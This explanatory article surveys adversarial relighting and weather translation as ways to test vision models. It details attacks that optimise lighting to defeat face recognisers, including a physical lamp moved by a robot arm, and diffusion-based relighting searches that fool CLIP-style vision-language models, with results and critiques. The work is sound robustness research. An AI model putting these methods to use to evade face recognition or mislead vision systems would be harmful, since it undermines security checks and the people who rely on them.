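# Adversarial relighting and weather editing: testing vision systems with generated light and weather

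## How light and weather can be changed in an image, and when that counts as an attack

Adversarial relighting means changing the lighting of an image, but not its content, to make a computer vision model make a mistake. In weather translation, a related technique, a learned generator turns an image of a scene into one of the same scene in different weather or at a different time of day. Researchers use both to test face recognition, the driving networks of autonomous cars, and vision-language models, which relate images to text to label images, caption them or answer questions about them.

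Suppose a photograph shows a street at noon, with a woman on a crossing and a stop sign. One edit changes the scene to night, and another adds heavy rain. Much of a model's output should stay the same after both edits. The woman is still on the crossing, the sign is still a stop sign, and the road bends the same way, so a network that outputs a steering angle should output nearly the same one. Other outputs should change. The caption "a sunny street" is now wrong, and a car should go slower on the wet road than it did at noon. Whether the content has stayed the same therefore depends on the question, so a test has to specify the question before a changed answer can count as an error.

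### Why a pixel bound cannot describe nightfall

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has built to make a model err. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts from an image x that the model handles correctly and adds a small perturbation δ. The size of δ is measured by its Lp norm and cannot exceed a bound ε, written ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and when ε is small a person cannot tell the two images apart.

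A change of light does not fit this scheme. Suppose the bound lets each pixel change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nightfall takes a sunlit road surface from perhaps 180 down to 40 and darkens the rest of the picture in a similar way, so the night image lies far outside the bound. Raising the bound to 140 does not help, because a bound that large would also allow changes that paint out a stop sign. The norm measures how far the pixels change but not whether they change together, as they do when the sun goes down. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) illustrates the gap with a traffic sign on a sunny day and in a snowstorm. The sign is the same, but no small additive noise turns one picture into the other.

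Attacks without a pixel bound are called "unrestricted", which is slightly misleading, since the edited image must still mean what the original meant. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines these attacks by three conditions. The label people most often give the edited image must be the same as the original's. The model must classify the original correctly but give the edited image a different label. People must also rate the edited image as no more "modified" than images from the original collection, within a stated tolerance. A street scene convincingly changed to night can meet all three conditions even if almost every pixel has changed. But the definition does not require that real light could have produced the image, and much of the disagreement over what these tests show comes from that omission.

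### Attackers and testers

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker may want a specific error or any error, may know the inside of the model (white box) or only be able to send it inputs (black box), and may face tight or loose limits on those inputs. Relighting usually falls under what they call content-preserving perturbation. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person, but it can differ visibly from the original. Their example is a pirate who streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers accept visible cropping as long as they can follow the fight. When someone aims a lamp at his own face in front of a security camera, the guard has no original to compare with, so the scene only has to look unremarkable.

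Many weather studies involve no attacker, since nobody can control the weather. In *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2021) wanted to find the conditions under which a driving network is more prone to errors, which is a tester's aim. A single image that causes one failure is enough for an attacker, but a tester learns little from it and wants to know whether the same kind of rain also causes failures on other streets.

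Testers must also choose between measuring the average case and the worst case. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) measures the average. It defines corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy over corruptions drawn from a fixed distribution, and approximates this with 75 ready-made corruptions, each type at five levels of severity. These corruptions do not depend on the model under test. A worst-case test searches for the condition that harms the model most, called an optimised condition. Its natural control is a random condition, which the experimenter draws without looking at the model's output. If random conditions do almost as much damage, the search has added little and the model is generally weak in changed light. If only the optimised condition does damage, the weakness may be narrow. Neither result shows how often the condition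 occurs outdoors.

### What a pixel records

In the simplest account of image formation, the brightness of a pixel is a product:

image = reflectance × shading

Reflectance, or albedo, is the fraction of incoming light that a surface sends back, and is a property of the material, such as paint, cloth or skin. Shading is the amount of light that reaches the surface, which depends on the lighting and on the surface normal, the direction the surface faces at that point. A wall with reflectance 0.8 in half light has a brightness of 0.4, and so does a darker wall with reflectance 0.4 in full light. It is impossible to tell from the photograph alone which wall it shows, so relighting a photograph always involves a guess.

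Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, relight faces by assuming that skin is matte. They estimate the face's surface normals and the original light, compute the shading before and after the change, and multiply each pixel by the ratio of new shading to old. If the shading at a pixel drops from 0.5 to 0.25, a brightness of 0.4 becomes 0.2. The reflectance cancels out, so they don't need to estimate it, but the result still depends on their estimate of the old shading. Where that shading was close to zero, as in a deep shadow, a small error in the estimate can cause a large error in the image.

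The light also needs a description, preferably one with few enough numbers to search over. Spherical harmonics are patterns on a sphere, ordered from smooth to fine. Enough of them, added in the right amounts, can reproduce any distribution of light around an object, much as pure tones add up to a sound. The smoothest pattern is an even glow from all sides. The next three make the light stronger from one side than the other along each axis of space, and another five add the next level of detail. In *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps*, Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan (2001) found that nine coefficients, one for each of these patterns, reproduce shading with an average error of about 1%. They assumed matte surfaces, distant light, no cast shadows and no light bouncing between surfaces, so that shading depends only on the surface normal.

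Because of these assumptions, the description leaves out the shadow that a nose casts on a cheek, the shine on a forehead, and the effect of a lamp held close to the face. Some sets of nine numbers also don't correspond to any possible light. If the directional terms are too strong for the amount of even glow, some direction would have to supply a negative amount of light.

### Learning the weather from unpaired photographs

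Weather is harder to describe with equations. Fog has a standard one, which fades each point towards a pale grey the farther away it is. Robey and colleagues say that no analytic model describes how to change the weather in an image, which is too strong for fog but fair for the sheen of a wet road or snow on a parked van. The alternative is to learn the change from photographs. Nobody has photographs of the same street at the same instant in sun and in rain, so unpaired translation learns from two separate collections, one of sunny streets and one of rainy streets, whose images are not matched to each other.

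Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, train a generator together with a discriminator, a second network that classifies images as real or generated. To turn sunny scenes into rainy ones, the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real rainy photographs. This makes the outputs as a collection resemble rainy photographs, but it doesn't ensure that each output shows the same scene as its input. The generator could turn every sunny street into a perfect photograph of some other rainy street, and the two collections would still match. Their system, CycleGAN, therefore adds a second generator that maps rain back to sun, and penalises any difference between the original picture and the one that returns from the round trip. This penalty has ten times the weight of the discriminator's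 term in the training objective. It rules out many unwanted changes, but a pair of generators that both swapped red and green traffic lights would incur no penalty, because the second swap would undo the first.

Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, make the stronger assumption that a sunny image and its rainy counterpart share one underlying code, a compact description along the lines of "car in front, trees in back". Their system, UNIT, uses separate decoders to produce the two versions from that code. They trained it on frames from driving videos, including 86,165 sunny or daytime images, 28,915 rainy ones and 36,280 taken at night, and found that translations that have to add detail, such as night to day, are usually harder. The street scenes had no correct translations to compare against, so they measured accuracy by translating satellite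 photographs into maps, where the right output was known. About 57% of pixels had the right colour with only the shared code or only the round-trip penalty, and 60% did with both.

UNIT produces one output for each input, yet a street can be rainy in many ways. To allow for this variety, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, introduced MUNIT, which splits the code in two. The content code holds the scene's spatial structure and has the same form for every kind of weather. The style code determines how that structure looks, and each kind of weather has its own set of styles. To make a sunny street rainy, MUNIT extracts the content code, discards the sunny style, randomly samples a rain style vector from a normal distribution, and decodes the two together. A different style vector gives different rain on the same street. Users can also take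 the style from a single reference photograph.

Style affects the whole image. The encoder averages over all positions to extract a style vector, and the decoder uses that vector to set the strength and offset of each internal feature channel across the entire image. Changing the style therefore cannot alter one particular puddle alone. The numbers in the vector also have no labelled meanings, and Li and colleagues point out that one style vector may mix light effects, cloud patterns and the amount of rain.

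MUNIT's content code may not reliably preserve an image's label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 restatement of MUNIT, assigns "higher level features such as the label" to the content code, but MUNIT assumes this separation and trains without labels that could confirm it. A survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020), calls unpaired translation inherently ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single correct answer, even with a shared code or a round-trip penalty.

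### Relighting with a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with noise and removing it in steps, using a network to predict what to subtract each time. *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2025) presents IC-Light, which guides this process with the input picture and a description of the desired light. The description may be a text prompt ("sunlight from the left side, beach"), a background image whose light the subject should match, or an environment map (a small picture of the light arriving from every direction). The training set holds more than ten million images: ordinary photographs with artificially altered light, renderings of 3D objects, and pictures from light stages (rigs that illuminate a subject one lamp at a time).

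A network with that much freedom can change the subject itself as well as its lighting. To prevent this, IC-Light's training uses the fact that light is additive. If pixel values are proportional to the light, a photograph with only lamp A on plus one with only lamp B on equals the photograph with both on. During training, the developers split each environment map into two random parts and penalised the network when its predictions for the parts did not combine into its prediction for the whole. When they removed this penalty, some outputs lost the difference between red and blue. They also measured LPIPS, the distance between two images' features inside a pretrained neural network, where a lower value means a closer match. On 50,000 rendered test samples, for which the correct relit image is available, the LPIPS distance was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.19 without it. Removing the ordinary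 photographs from the training set caused other errors; for example, a yellow hat could come out black.

These results suggest that IC-Light mostly preserves surface colours, but they do not show that it simulates light accurately. The additivity penalty has a tenth of the weight of the main training objective and works through a small learned network, so it encourages correct behaviour without guaranteeing it in any one image. The prompts include some as stylised as "neo punk, city night", and the text-guided version also paints a new background, which matters if the vision model is asked about the whole scene. *Training-Free Multi-View Extension of IC-Light for Textual Position-Aware Scene Relighting* (2025) adds that IC-Light has no mechanism for keeping two views of a scene consistent. Newer editors offer more physical controls. For example, *LightMover* (2026), trained on rendered pairs,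 lets the user set the position, colour and intensity of a light.

### The search, and where its limit sits

One formula covers all of these methods. Write G(x, c) for the image that a generator makes from photograph x under condition c, where c may be nine lighting coefficients, a style vector or a prompt. Let y be the correct answer, and let the loss be a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The problem, in the form that Robey and colleagues gave it, is to

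choose c in C to maximise loss(model(G(x, c)), y)

where C is the set of permitted conditions. The search is a loop: generate an image, run the model, compute the loss, adjust c. With access to the inside of the model and the generator, the gradient of the loss gives the direction of the adjustment. Without it, a method such as CMA-ES samples a batch of conditions, keeps the most harmful and samples again around them. Pixel noise is the special case G(x, c) = x + c with C a small ball. Robey and colleagues use the search for training, so that the model learns from its worst images.

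A tester looks for one condition c that maximises the average loss over many photographs. This is harder than finding a condition that works on a single photograph, since a style that causes an error on one frame may cause none on a thousand others. Li and colleagues take this approach, applying each candidate style to a whole set of driving scenes. When nobody knows the correct answer, testers use a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs. For steering, the angle in the rainy version should stay within a bound of the angle in the original.

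The choice of C largely determines which changes stay plausible. The face attack of Zhang, Guo and colleagues limits physical quantities, allowing none of the nine coefficients to change by more than ε. The changed coefficients still describe light, apart from the impossible combinations mentioned above.

With MUNIT, the limit can be set on the style vector. During training, the discriminator only judged images with styles from the bell-shaped distribution, so a search far from its centre produces images that the training never pushed to look like rain. Fazlija and colleagues note that this kind of limit leaves the changes to the pixels unconstrained. A limit on the pixels keeps the image close to the original, but it rules out nightfall and still allows speckle that no real light could produce.

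C also matters because the search looks for high loss, whatever the cause. If the generator smears the stop sign at some value of c and the loss there is high, the search will settle on that value as readily as on a truly difficult light. An optimised condition is therefore more likely than a random one to trigger a generator defect, so a higher failure rate under optimisation can reflect weaknesses in both the generator and the network being tested.

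### Realism, physical plausibility and label preservation

Three properties of an edited image distinguish those cases. Realism is how much the image looks like a photograph, as judged by a person or measured by a score. Physical plausibility is whether some real arrangement of light, air and surfaces could have produced it. Label preservation is whether the correct answer is the same as for the original image.

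An edited image can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the night version of the street shows a street lamp reflected in wet asphalt, but there is no lamp. Most people would take it for a photograph, so it is realistic, but no street could look like that. A face lit from below by a single green bulb is physically possible, but many viewers would call the picture a fake. If the noon street is darkened until the woman on the crossing merges with the black behind her, the image is realistic and physically possible but no longer keeps its label. A person would also report an empty crossing from that picture, so the same answer from a model is poor evidence of a flaw in the model, though it may be a good reason to fit headlights or a second sensor. Coloured speckle over the noon photograph keeps the label, because the woman and the sign remain in plain view, but the image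 is neither realistic nor physically possible.

Studies often report automatic scores as measures of realism. NIQE measures how much an image's local brightness statistics differ from those of a set of undistorted natural photographs, without needing an original for comparison. BRISQUE feeds similar statistics to a model fitted to people's quality ratings of distorted images. Lower scores are better on both. LPIPS compares an image with a reference, so if the reference is the noon photograph, even a perfect nightfall will count as a large change. None of the three contains a model of light, so an image that shows a lamp's reflection but no lamp may pass all of them. Only experiments with people can establish how closely these scores follow human judgements of realism.

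## Optimised lighting on faces, on screen and under a real lamp

In face recognition, the correct answer does not depend on the lighting. A modern recogniser turns each photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 for ArcFace). Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. To compare two photographs, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports a match.

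Zhang and colleagues searched for lighting that lowers the similarity score between two photographs of the same person. In their opening example, relighting one photograph reduces the score from 0.8069 to 0.4068. They posted the study in 2021 and published the journal version in 2024. The recognisers they tested, FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace, date from 2015 to 2019, so the results are for an older generation of systems.

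### Dividing out the old light

The ratio that relights a face comes from the product of reflectance and shading, I = R × f(N, L), where f computes the shading from the surface normal N and the nine lighting coefficients L. Under a new light L', the same skin has brightness I' = R × f(N, L'). Dividing the second equation by the first removes the reflectance R:

I' = f(N, L') / f(N, L) × I

Two patches of skin each have a reflectance of 0.5. The first is on a lit cheek, where the old shading is 0.8, so its brightness is 0.4. If the new light gives a shading of 0.6, the ratio of new to old shading is 0.75 and the new brightness is 0.3, which is correct. The second is in the shadow beside the nose, where the old shading is 0.05 and the brightness is 0.025. If the new light raises the shading there to 0.5, the ratio is 10 and the new brightness is 0.25, which is also correct.

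If the estimate of the old shading is too low by 0.02 in both places, the cheek comes out at 0.308 instead of 0.3, an error of less than 3%, while the shadow comes out at 0.417 instead of 0.25, an error of about 67%. The formula also amplifies noise in the shadow. A brightness of 0.025 is about level 6 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a camera error of one level there becomes an error of ten. The formula can therefore leave blotches in former shadows that no lamp would produce, and a search will favour them if they lower the similarity. Ordinary photographs add another error because cameras apply a tone curve, so pixel values are not proportional to light. The published equations have no step that undoes the curve.

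### Searching nine numbers

Zhang and colleagues call their main method AQ-ARA, for albedo-quotient-based adversarial relighting attack. It chooses L' to

minimise cos(φ(I'), φ(I)), with |L'ᵢ − Lᵢ| ≤ ε for each of the nine coefficients

where φ is the recogniser's embedding. The search takes ten steps. At each one it computes, for every coefficient, whether a small increase would raise or lower the similarity, and then moves the coefficient by ε/10 in the harmful direction. It uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size. Ten steps of ε/10 add up to ε, so the search cannot leave the permitted range, and a coefficient whose gradient never changes sign ends exactly at the limit. For the random condition, the experimenters drew each of the nine changes uniformly between −ε and ε.

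The tests used two public collections of face photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, with sixteen pictures per person. Eight served as unaltered references, and the other eight were relit. The recogniser then compared every reference with every relit picture. This is harder for the attack than the search itself, which only drives a picture away from its own original, because the effect has to carry over to other photographs of the same person.

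The score is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct matches against false ones as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that two random pictures of the same person get a higher similarity than two random pictures of different people. A perfect recogniser scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The results for FaceNet on CelebA follow, with the BRISQUE image-quality score (lower is better).

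| Bound ε | AUC, optimised light | AUC, random light | BRISQUE, optimised | BRISQUE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.9965 | 0.9965 | 33.48 | 33.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.9946 | 0.9962 | 33.24 | 33.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.9841 | 0.9953 | 34.38 | 33.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.8952 | 0.9928 | 39.87 | 34.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7245 | 0.9506 | 44.68 | 38.10 |

Results for VGGFace2 were similar. The AUC fell from 0.9736 without an attack to 0.6789 under optimised light at the largest bound, and to 0.9116 under random light.

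Up to a bound of 0.2, the search has little effect and the images' BRISQUE quality score does not change. The serious damage comes at 0.4 and 0.8, where the score also gets clearly worse. Regardless of how well BRISQUE measures realism, the study has no example of a large effect at an unchanged score.

Comparing results within a row also overstates the advantage of the search. A uniform draw moves a coefficient by ε/2 on average, whereas signed steps tend to carry it to the limit, so the optimised light usually differs more from the original, in addition to changing in a more harmful direction. A fairer comparison sets optimised light at 0.4 against random light at 0.8. The average random change is then 0.4, which is the search's limit, and the BRISQUE scores are close (39.87 and 38.10). Optimised light still gives a lower AUC than random light, 0.8952 against 0.9506, but the gap is about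 0.06 rather than the 0.23 in the bottom row.

The control is also in doubt because the paper describes it in two ways. In one passage the random lights are applied with the quotient formula, and in another with DPR (deep portrait relighting), a trained network that redraws a face under nine given lighting coefficients. If DPR made the random pictures, the formula's errors in shadows would appear only in the optimised ones, and some of the gap between the two sets would come from the renderer.

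Pictures made against FaceNet also worked on recognisers that were not used in the search. At a bound of 0.4 on CelebA, the AUC fell by 0.101 for FaceNet, 0.107 for ArcFace and 0.113 for CosFace. An attacker therefore need not know which recogniser is in use. The cause of these drops is less clear, because the optimised light may remove something that all three networks rely on, or the relighting may simply degrade the picture for any network.

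### A network that predicts the harmful light

Ten steps per picture is slow for large sets of pictures, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a network, ARNet, that produces the relit face in one pass. They call this version AP-ARA (auto-predictive). The first part of ARNet estimates the original light and extracts compact codes for the face and the light. A small middle part turns the light code into a code for an adversarial light, and the last part redraws the face under that light.

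The estimating and redrawing parts first learned ordinary relighting from pairs of pictures with known light. The experimenters then froze both parts and trained the middle one on a loss with two terms, the cosine similarity between the relit face and its original, and the average change per pixel. The pixel term restrains the change in place of an ε limit on the light, whether or not a real lamp could have caused that change. In the "dynamic" variant, the weights of one layer depend on the face.

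Against FaceNet on CelebA, the AUC was 0.9631 for the static variant and 0.9633 for the dynamic one. Both fall between AQ-ARA's results at bounds of 0.2 and 0.4. The dynamic variant helped only on VGGFace2, where its AUC was 0.9156, compared with 0.9319 for the static variant. AQ-ARA tends to produce light from one direction, while AP-ARA's lighting patterns are too complex to describe that way.

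On CelebA, the static variant of AP-ARA affected FaceNet least, although FaceNet supervised its training. It lowered FaceNet's AUC by 0.033, ArcFace's by 0.091 and CosFace's by 0.092. If ARNet had found a weakness peculiar to FaceNet, FaceNet's AUC should have fallen most. ArcFace and CosFace may be more sensitive to changed light, or to having a network redraw the face at all. The study does not include a control that could separate these explanations, such as having ARNet redraw each face under its original light.

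### Light from below

To find which light directions were harmful, Zhang and colleagues rendered the original and the optimised light on a plain sphere and marked the point where the two renderings differed most. For small bounds, the marks clustered at four positions around the centre. For bounds of 0.4 and 0.8, more directions became harmful, and FaceNet was most sensitive to light from below.

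Relighting also reduced face recognition in an experiment that did not search for the most harmful light. Varkarakis, Yao and Corcoran (2021), in *Towards End-to-End Neural Face Authentication in the Wild*, used DPR to light faces from the top, left, right and bottom, and tested ArcFace on the results. They set the threshold so that only one stranger in 10,000 would pass. This is closer to how a door lock or a phone works than an AUC, which averages over all thresholds. ArcFace recognised 99% of same-person pairs in the original photographs. With one picture of each pair relit, it recognised 92.5% under top light, about 85% under side light and 72.5% under bottom light.

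The agreement makes it less likely that the bottom-light result is an accident of the quotient formula, because DPR is a different renderer. But both renderers describe light by the same nine coefficients, and Varkarakis and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy when they ran similar tests on two collections of faces photographed under several real lights. They attribute this to the collections, which hold 126 and 103 people and only three and four kinds of lighting, all in controlled rooms. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall to 72.5% is due to the light and how much to DPR.

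They also note that light from below distorts the features most obviously to a human eye. People may therefore also find these faces harder to match, but neither study tested this.

### A bulb on a robot arm

The third version of the attack, Phy-ARA (physical), replaces the edit with a real lamp. Zhang and colleagues photographed a volunteer with a fixed camera and ran AQ-ARA on the picture to obtain nine harmful lighting coefficients. To turn these into a position for one bulb, their system shades an imaginary sphere with them. The brightest point on the sphere gives the bulb's direction, and the size of the bright area around it gives the distance. The system then estimates the current lighting from the live camera picture, shades a second sphere with it, and moves the bulb with a robot arm until the two spheres match.

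FaceNet's similarity score between the volunteer and a reference photograph was 0.7099 before the attack. It fell to 0.3107 in the edited picture and to 0.5896 in the new photograph under the bulb. The real lamp thus lowered the score by 0.120, about 30% of the 0.399 reduction from the edit.

Zhang and colleagues give no threshold for a match, but other measurements of FaceNet allow a rough comparison. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured the straight-line distance between FaceNet embeddings on a standard set of photographs. The distance averaged 0.67 for two pictures of the same person and 1.38 for pictures of different people, with a midpoint of about 1.02. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 × similarity), so the volunteer's distances are 0.76 before the attack, 1.17 in the edited picture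 and 0.91 under the lamp. The edited picture is closer to the average for different people, while the real photograph under the lamp is still closer to the average for the same person. The two studies used different photographs and perhaps different versions of FaceNet, so the comparison is only approximate.

With only one volunteer, the experiment cannot show how the remaining 30% would vary between faces. It also doesn't explain the missing 70%. The lamp may not have produced the intended lighting, because a single bulb cannot reproduce every pattern that nine coefficients describe. Alternatively, the lamp's lighting may have been right, and errors in the edited picture may have contributed to the low similarity.

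Studies that project a pattern onto the face have gone further in both respects. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, a feasibility study from 2020, tested 50 people with a projector. *ProjAttacker* (Liu et al., 2025) simulates how skin reflects the projected light and how the camera processes the result, so that the optimised pattern still works when projected onto a real face. But a guard would notice a projected texture, and projecting one doesn't test whether ordinary changes in lighting defeat a recogniser.

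### Could such a light exist?

Zhang and colleagues consider the edited and real pictures very similar and conclude that the adversarial light is reproducible. They have some evidence for this from one face and one roughly directional light. The claim is weaker for the large set of pictures behind the AUC scores, because the method leaves out effects that a real lamp always has and allows lights that no lamp can produce.

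Since the nine coefficients leave out cast shadows and highlights, the formula lights a face from below only by brightening surfaces that face down. A real lamp there would also cast the nose's shadow upwards and put a shine on damp skin. *3DPR* (2025), a paper on portrait relighting, reports the same limit in an earlier relighter that uses spherical harmonics, and finds that it distorts the person's identity in extreme cases. Such distortion matters most for attacks with a generative relighter, because a low similarity score is correct if the network has changed the shape of the nose. The quotient formula is safer because it changes the brightness of pixels without moving any features.

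The bound on the coefficients also permits impossible light, with directional coefficients too large for the even one. In the usual scaling, a directional coefficient of a real light can be at most √3 (about 1.73) times the even one, and it reaches that limit only when all the light comes from a single point. Suppose a face starts in perfectly even light, with an even coefficient of 1 and directional coefficients of 0. At a bound of 0.8, the search can lower the even coefficient to 0.2 and raise a directional one to 0.8, four times as large. Some directions would then have to supply negative light. The formula gives a negative brightness for skin that faces away from the source, which software can only replace with black.

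At a bound of 0.4, the same two changes give 0.6 and 0.4, both well within the limit. The risk of producing an impossible light is therefore greatest at 0.8, where FaceNet's AUC fell furthest. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of their optimised lights were impossible, though anyone with the coefficients could check.

Photographs from a light stage, each taken under one lamp, are a better basis for the search. Because light adds up, a weighted sum of them shows the subject under any mixture of the lamps. *POLAR* (2025) provides an open collection of such portraits, with the measured direction of each lamp. *Dior* (2026) builds training pictures of objects from sums of this kind and requires every weight to be zero or more. An attack that searched over weights with the same limit could not produce negative light. The photographs would already contain real shadows and highlights,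 so the attack would not need to divide out old shading. It would work only for people who have been photographed in the light stage, and only for lamps in the positions the stage has.

### Relighting as protection

Later work has mostly used the technique to protect the person in the picture. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide identity from recognition systems, describes two methods under adversarial illumination, the one by Zhang and colleagues and one that disturbs the patterned light of 3D face scanners. In *Lighting is Unreliable*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) relight face videos to conceal the heart rate, which software can read from tiny changes in the brightness of the skin. The relighting is too subtle to see, but it misled eleven methods for reading heart rate. Because the light directly interferes with the signal they measure, their failure is weaker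 evidence about a network's judgement than a failure in face recognition.

The closest successor to AQ-ARA, *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), defends against face swapping. A face-swapping model uses a built-in recogniser to extract the identity from a source photograph, then puts that identity on someone else's head. The defence alters the source photograph before its owner posts it, so that the swapped face looks like a different person. It optimises nine lighting coefficients against eight versions of ArcFace at once, with DPR as the renderer, and then adds faint pixel noise.

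Their limits on the light are stricter than a plain bound. They fix the coefficient for the even glow at 1, which prevents the search from lowering it as in the example above. They fix the second coefficient at 0 and penalise each of the other seven when it leaves the range common in the relighter's training data. This keeps the light close to what DPR has learned to render, which is not quite the same as keeping it physically possible. Each coefficient is penalised separately, by at most 1, so the search can still choose an unusual light if a gain elsewhere is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

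Lyu and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs on five face-swapping models. They counted an attack as successful when the source photograph was no longer the closest match to the swapped face among all 1,000. Without an attack, this happened in fewer than 2% of cases for four of the models. Relighting alone, without the pixel noise, raised the figure to between 50% and 54%. For one of the models, the similarity score between source and swapped face from Amazon's commercial recognition service also fell from 70 to 35 out of 100, so the effect extends to a recogniser that was not used in the search. The study did not test random lighting, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on the search.

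The study does measure how much less often the attack succeeds when the light must be more plausible. On the face-swapping model SimSwap, noise alone succeeded in 21% of cases, and noise with optimised light in 70%. When the experimenters made the penalty on unusual light ten times heavier, success fell to 43%. More than half of the gain from the light therefore depended on lighting coefficients that the heavier penalty discouraged. In a separate test, 72 people rated the pictures for visible artefacts, and 34.5% of the ratings reported strong ones, against 7.4% for untouched photographs. The altered pictures contained both the new light and the noise, so the ratings cannot be attributed to either alone.

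### Newer recognisers and possible defences

Recent recognisers cope better with simple changes of light. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 open models and three commercial services on pairs of photographs, with changes at five levels of severity. Averaged over those levels, FaceNet was 98.2% accurate when brightness changed, and three models from 2022 to 2024 (AdaFace, TransFace and TopoFR) reached 99.5% or more. Changes in contrast were harder, with accuracy falling to 84.6% for FaceNet, 92.9% for ArcFace, 94.8% for TopoFR, 96.9% for TransFace and 99.1% for AdaFace. TopoFR is the newest of the three recent models but scored lowest of them on contrast, so newer models are not always more resistant to poor light.

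These edits change the whole picture in the same way and have no lighting direction, so they do not test light from below. They are also made without searching for the settings most likely to make a model fail. A model that a random change barely affects may still fail under an optimised one, as FaceNet did at a bound of 0.4.

The commercial services often failed to find a face, so they had nothing to compare. Under changed contrast, Aliyun's service found no face in 35% of the pictures, although it judged 99.8% of the rest correctly. Varkarakis and colleagues dropped every photograph in which the face detector failed under any of their lights, about 6% of 30,000, so their figures would not count a person locked out because the camera found no face.

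The most direct defence is to train on relit faces. Varkarakis and colleagues continued ArcFace's training on about 98,000 pictures, a fifth of them original and the rest relit by DPR from the four main directions. The recogniser then matched more than 95% of same-person pairs under all eight directions tested, including four diagonal ones absent from the training set. Leroy and colleagues found a similar effect for facial attributes in general. Training recognisers further on generated faces in which one attribute varied made their embeddings less sensitive to that attribute. Kang and colleagues had less success with general-purpose defences. Training on adversarial pixel noise and transforming the input both brought limited gains, and networks that restore damaged pictures sometimes lowered accuracy by interfering with the face.

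The recovery to 95% has two caveats. DPR generated both the training and test pictures, so ArcFace may have learned to handle how DPR renders light as well as light itself. The test also used eight fixed light directions, and nobody ran a search like AQ-ARA against the retrained network to see whether training had removed the weak spots or moved them to lights between and beyond those eight.

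## Diffusion relighting against vision-language models

Nine coefficients can describe the light on a face, but not the light in a kitchen where a lamp brightens the table, leaves the far wall dark and casts a chair's shadow across the floor. In 2025, two attacks on vision-language models relit whole scenes with IC-Light, the diffusion model that redraws a picture to match a description of the light. The Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) searches for the positions and strengths of three lights. LightD gives IC-Light a picture that describes the light. It searches first for a gradient between two colours, then for the picture's individual pixels.

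The simplest models attacked are versions of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and other groups have since retrained. CLIP has one network that turns an image into an embedding and another that does the same for text. To classify a photograph, it picks from a list the category name whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. Captioning and question-answering models such as LLaVA and BLIP-2 attach a language model to an image network of this kind.

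### Searching over three lights

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, describe each of ITA's lights by four numbers: a horizontal position x, a vertical position y, an intensity I and a radius r. The light's brightness at a point z in the picture is

F(z) = I × exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2r²)

Each of the three blobs of light is round and fades from its centre, to 61% of its peak brightness at one radius and 14% at two. Added together, they form a map of light defined by twelve numbers, and IC-Light redraws the photograph to match it.

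Liu and colleagues treat IC-Light as a system without usable gradients, so they search with CMA-ES. In each round, CMA-ES draws 20 sets of twelve numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, squeezes them into the permitted ranges, relights the photograph with each set and scores the results. It then moves the distribution towards the most harmful sets and adjusts its width and shape. After at most 200 rounds, or 4,000 relit pictures, it draws the final lights from the distribution. The search takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per photograph, according to the supplement to *When Lighting Deceives*.

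The main term in the score is the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct category. The score also includes two penalties. The first, weighted 0.1, is the LPIPS distance from the original photograph, which should prevent over- and underexposure. The second, weighted 0.01, applies when two lights come within 50 pixels of each other, because all three could otherwise merge into one. However, the printed formula adds both penalties to a quantity that the search maximises, so taken literally it would favour merged lights and images that differ more from the original. This is probably a notation error, but it leaves some doubt about how strongly the penalties restrained the search.

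The tests used 300 photographs of 30 kinds of object from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For the random condition, the experimenters picked lights at random instead of searching for them. GPT-4o, itself a vision-language model, rated how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale and gave the unedited photographs 3.65.

| CLIP version | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, optimised | Naturalness, random | Naturalness, optimised |
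|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 2.56 | 2.11 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 2.48 | 2.17 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 2.33 | 2.15 |

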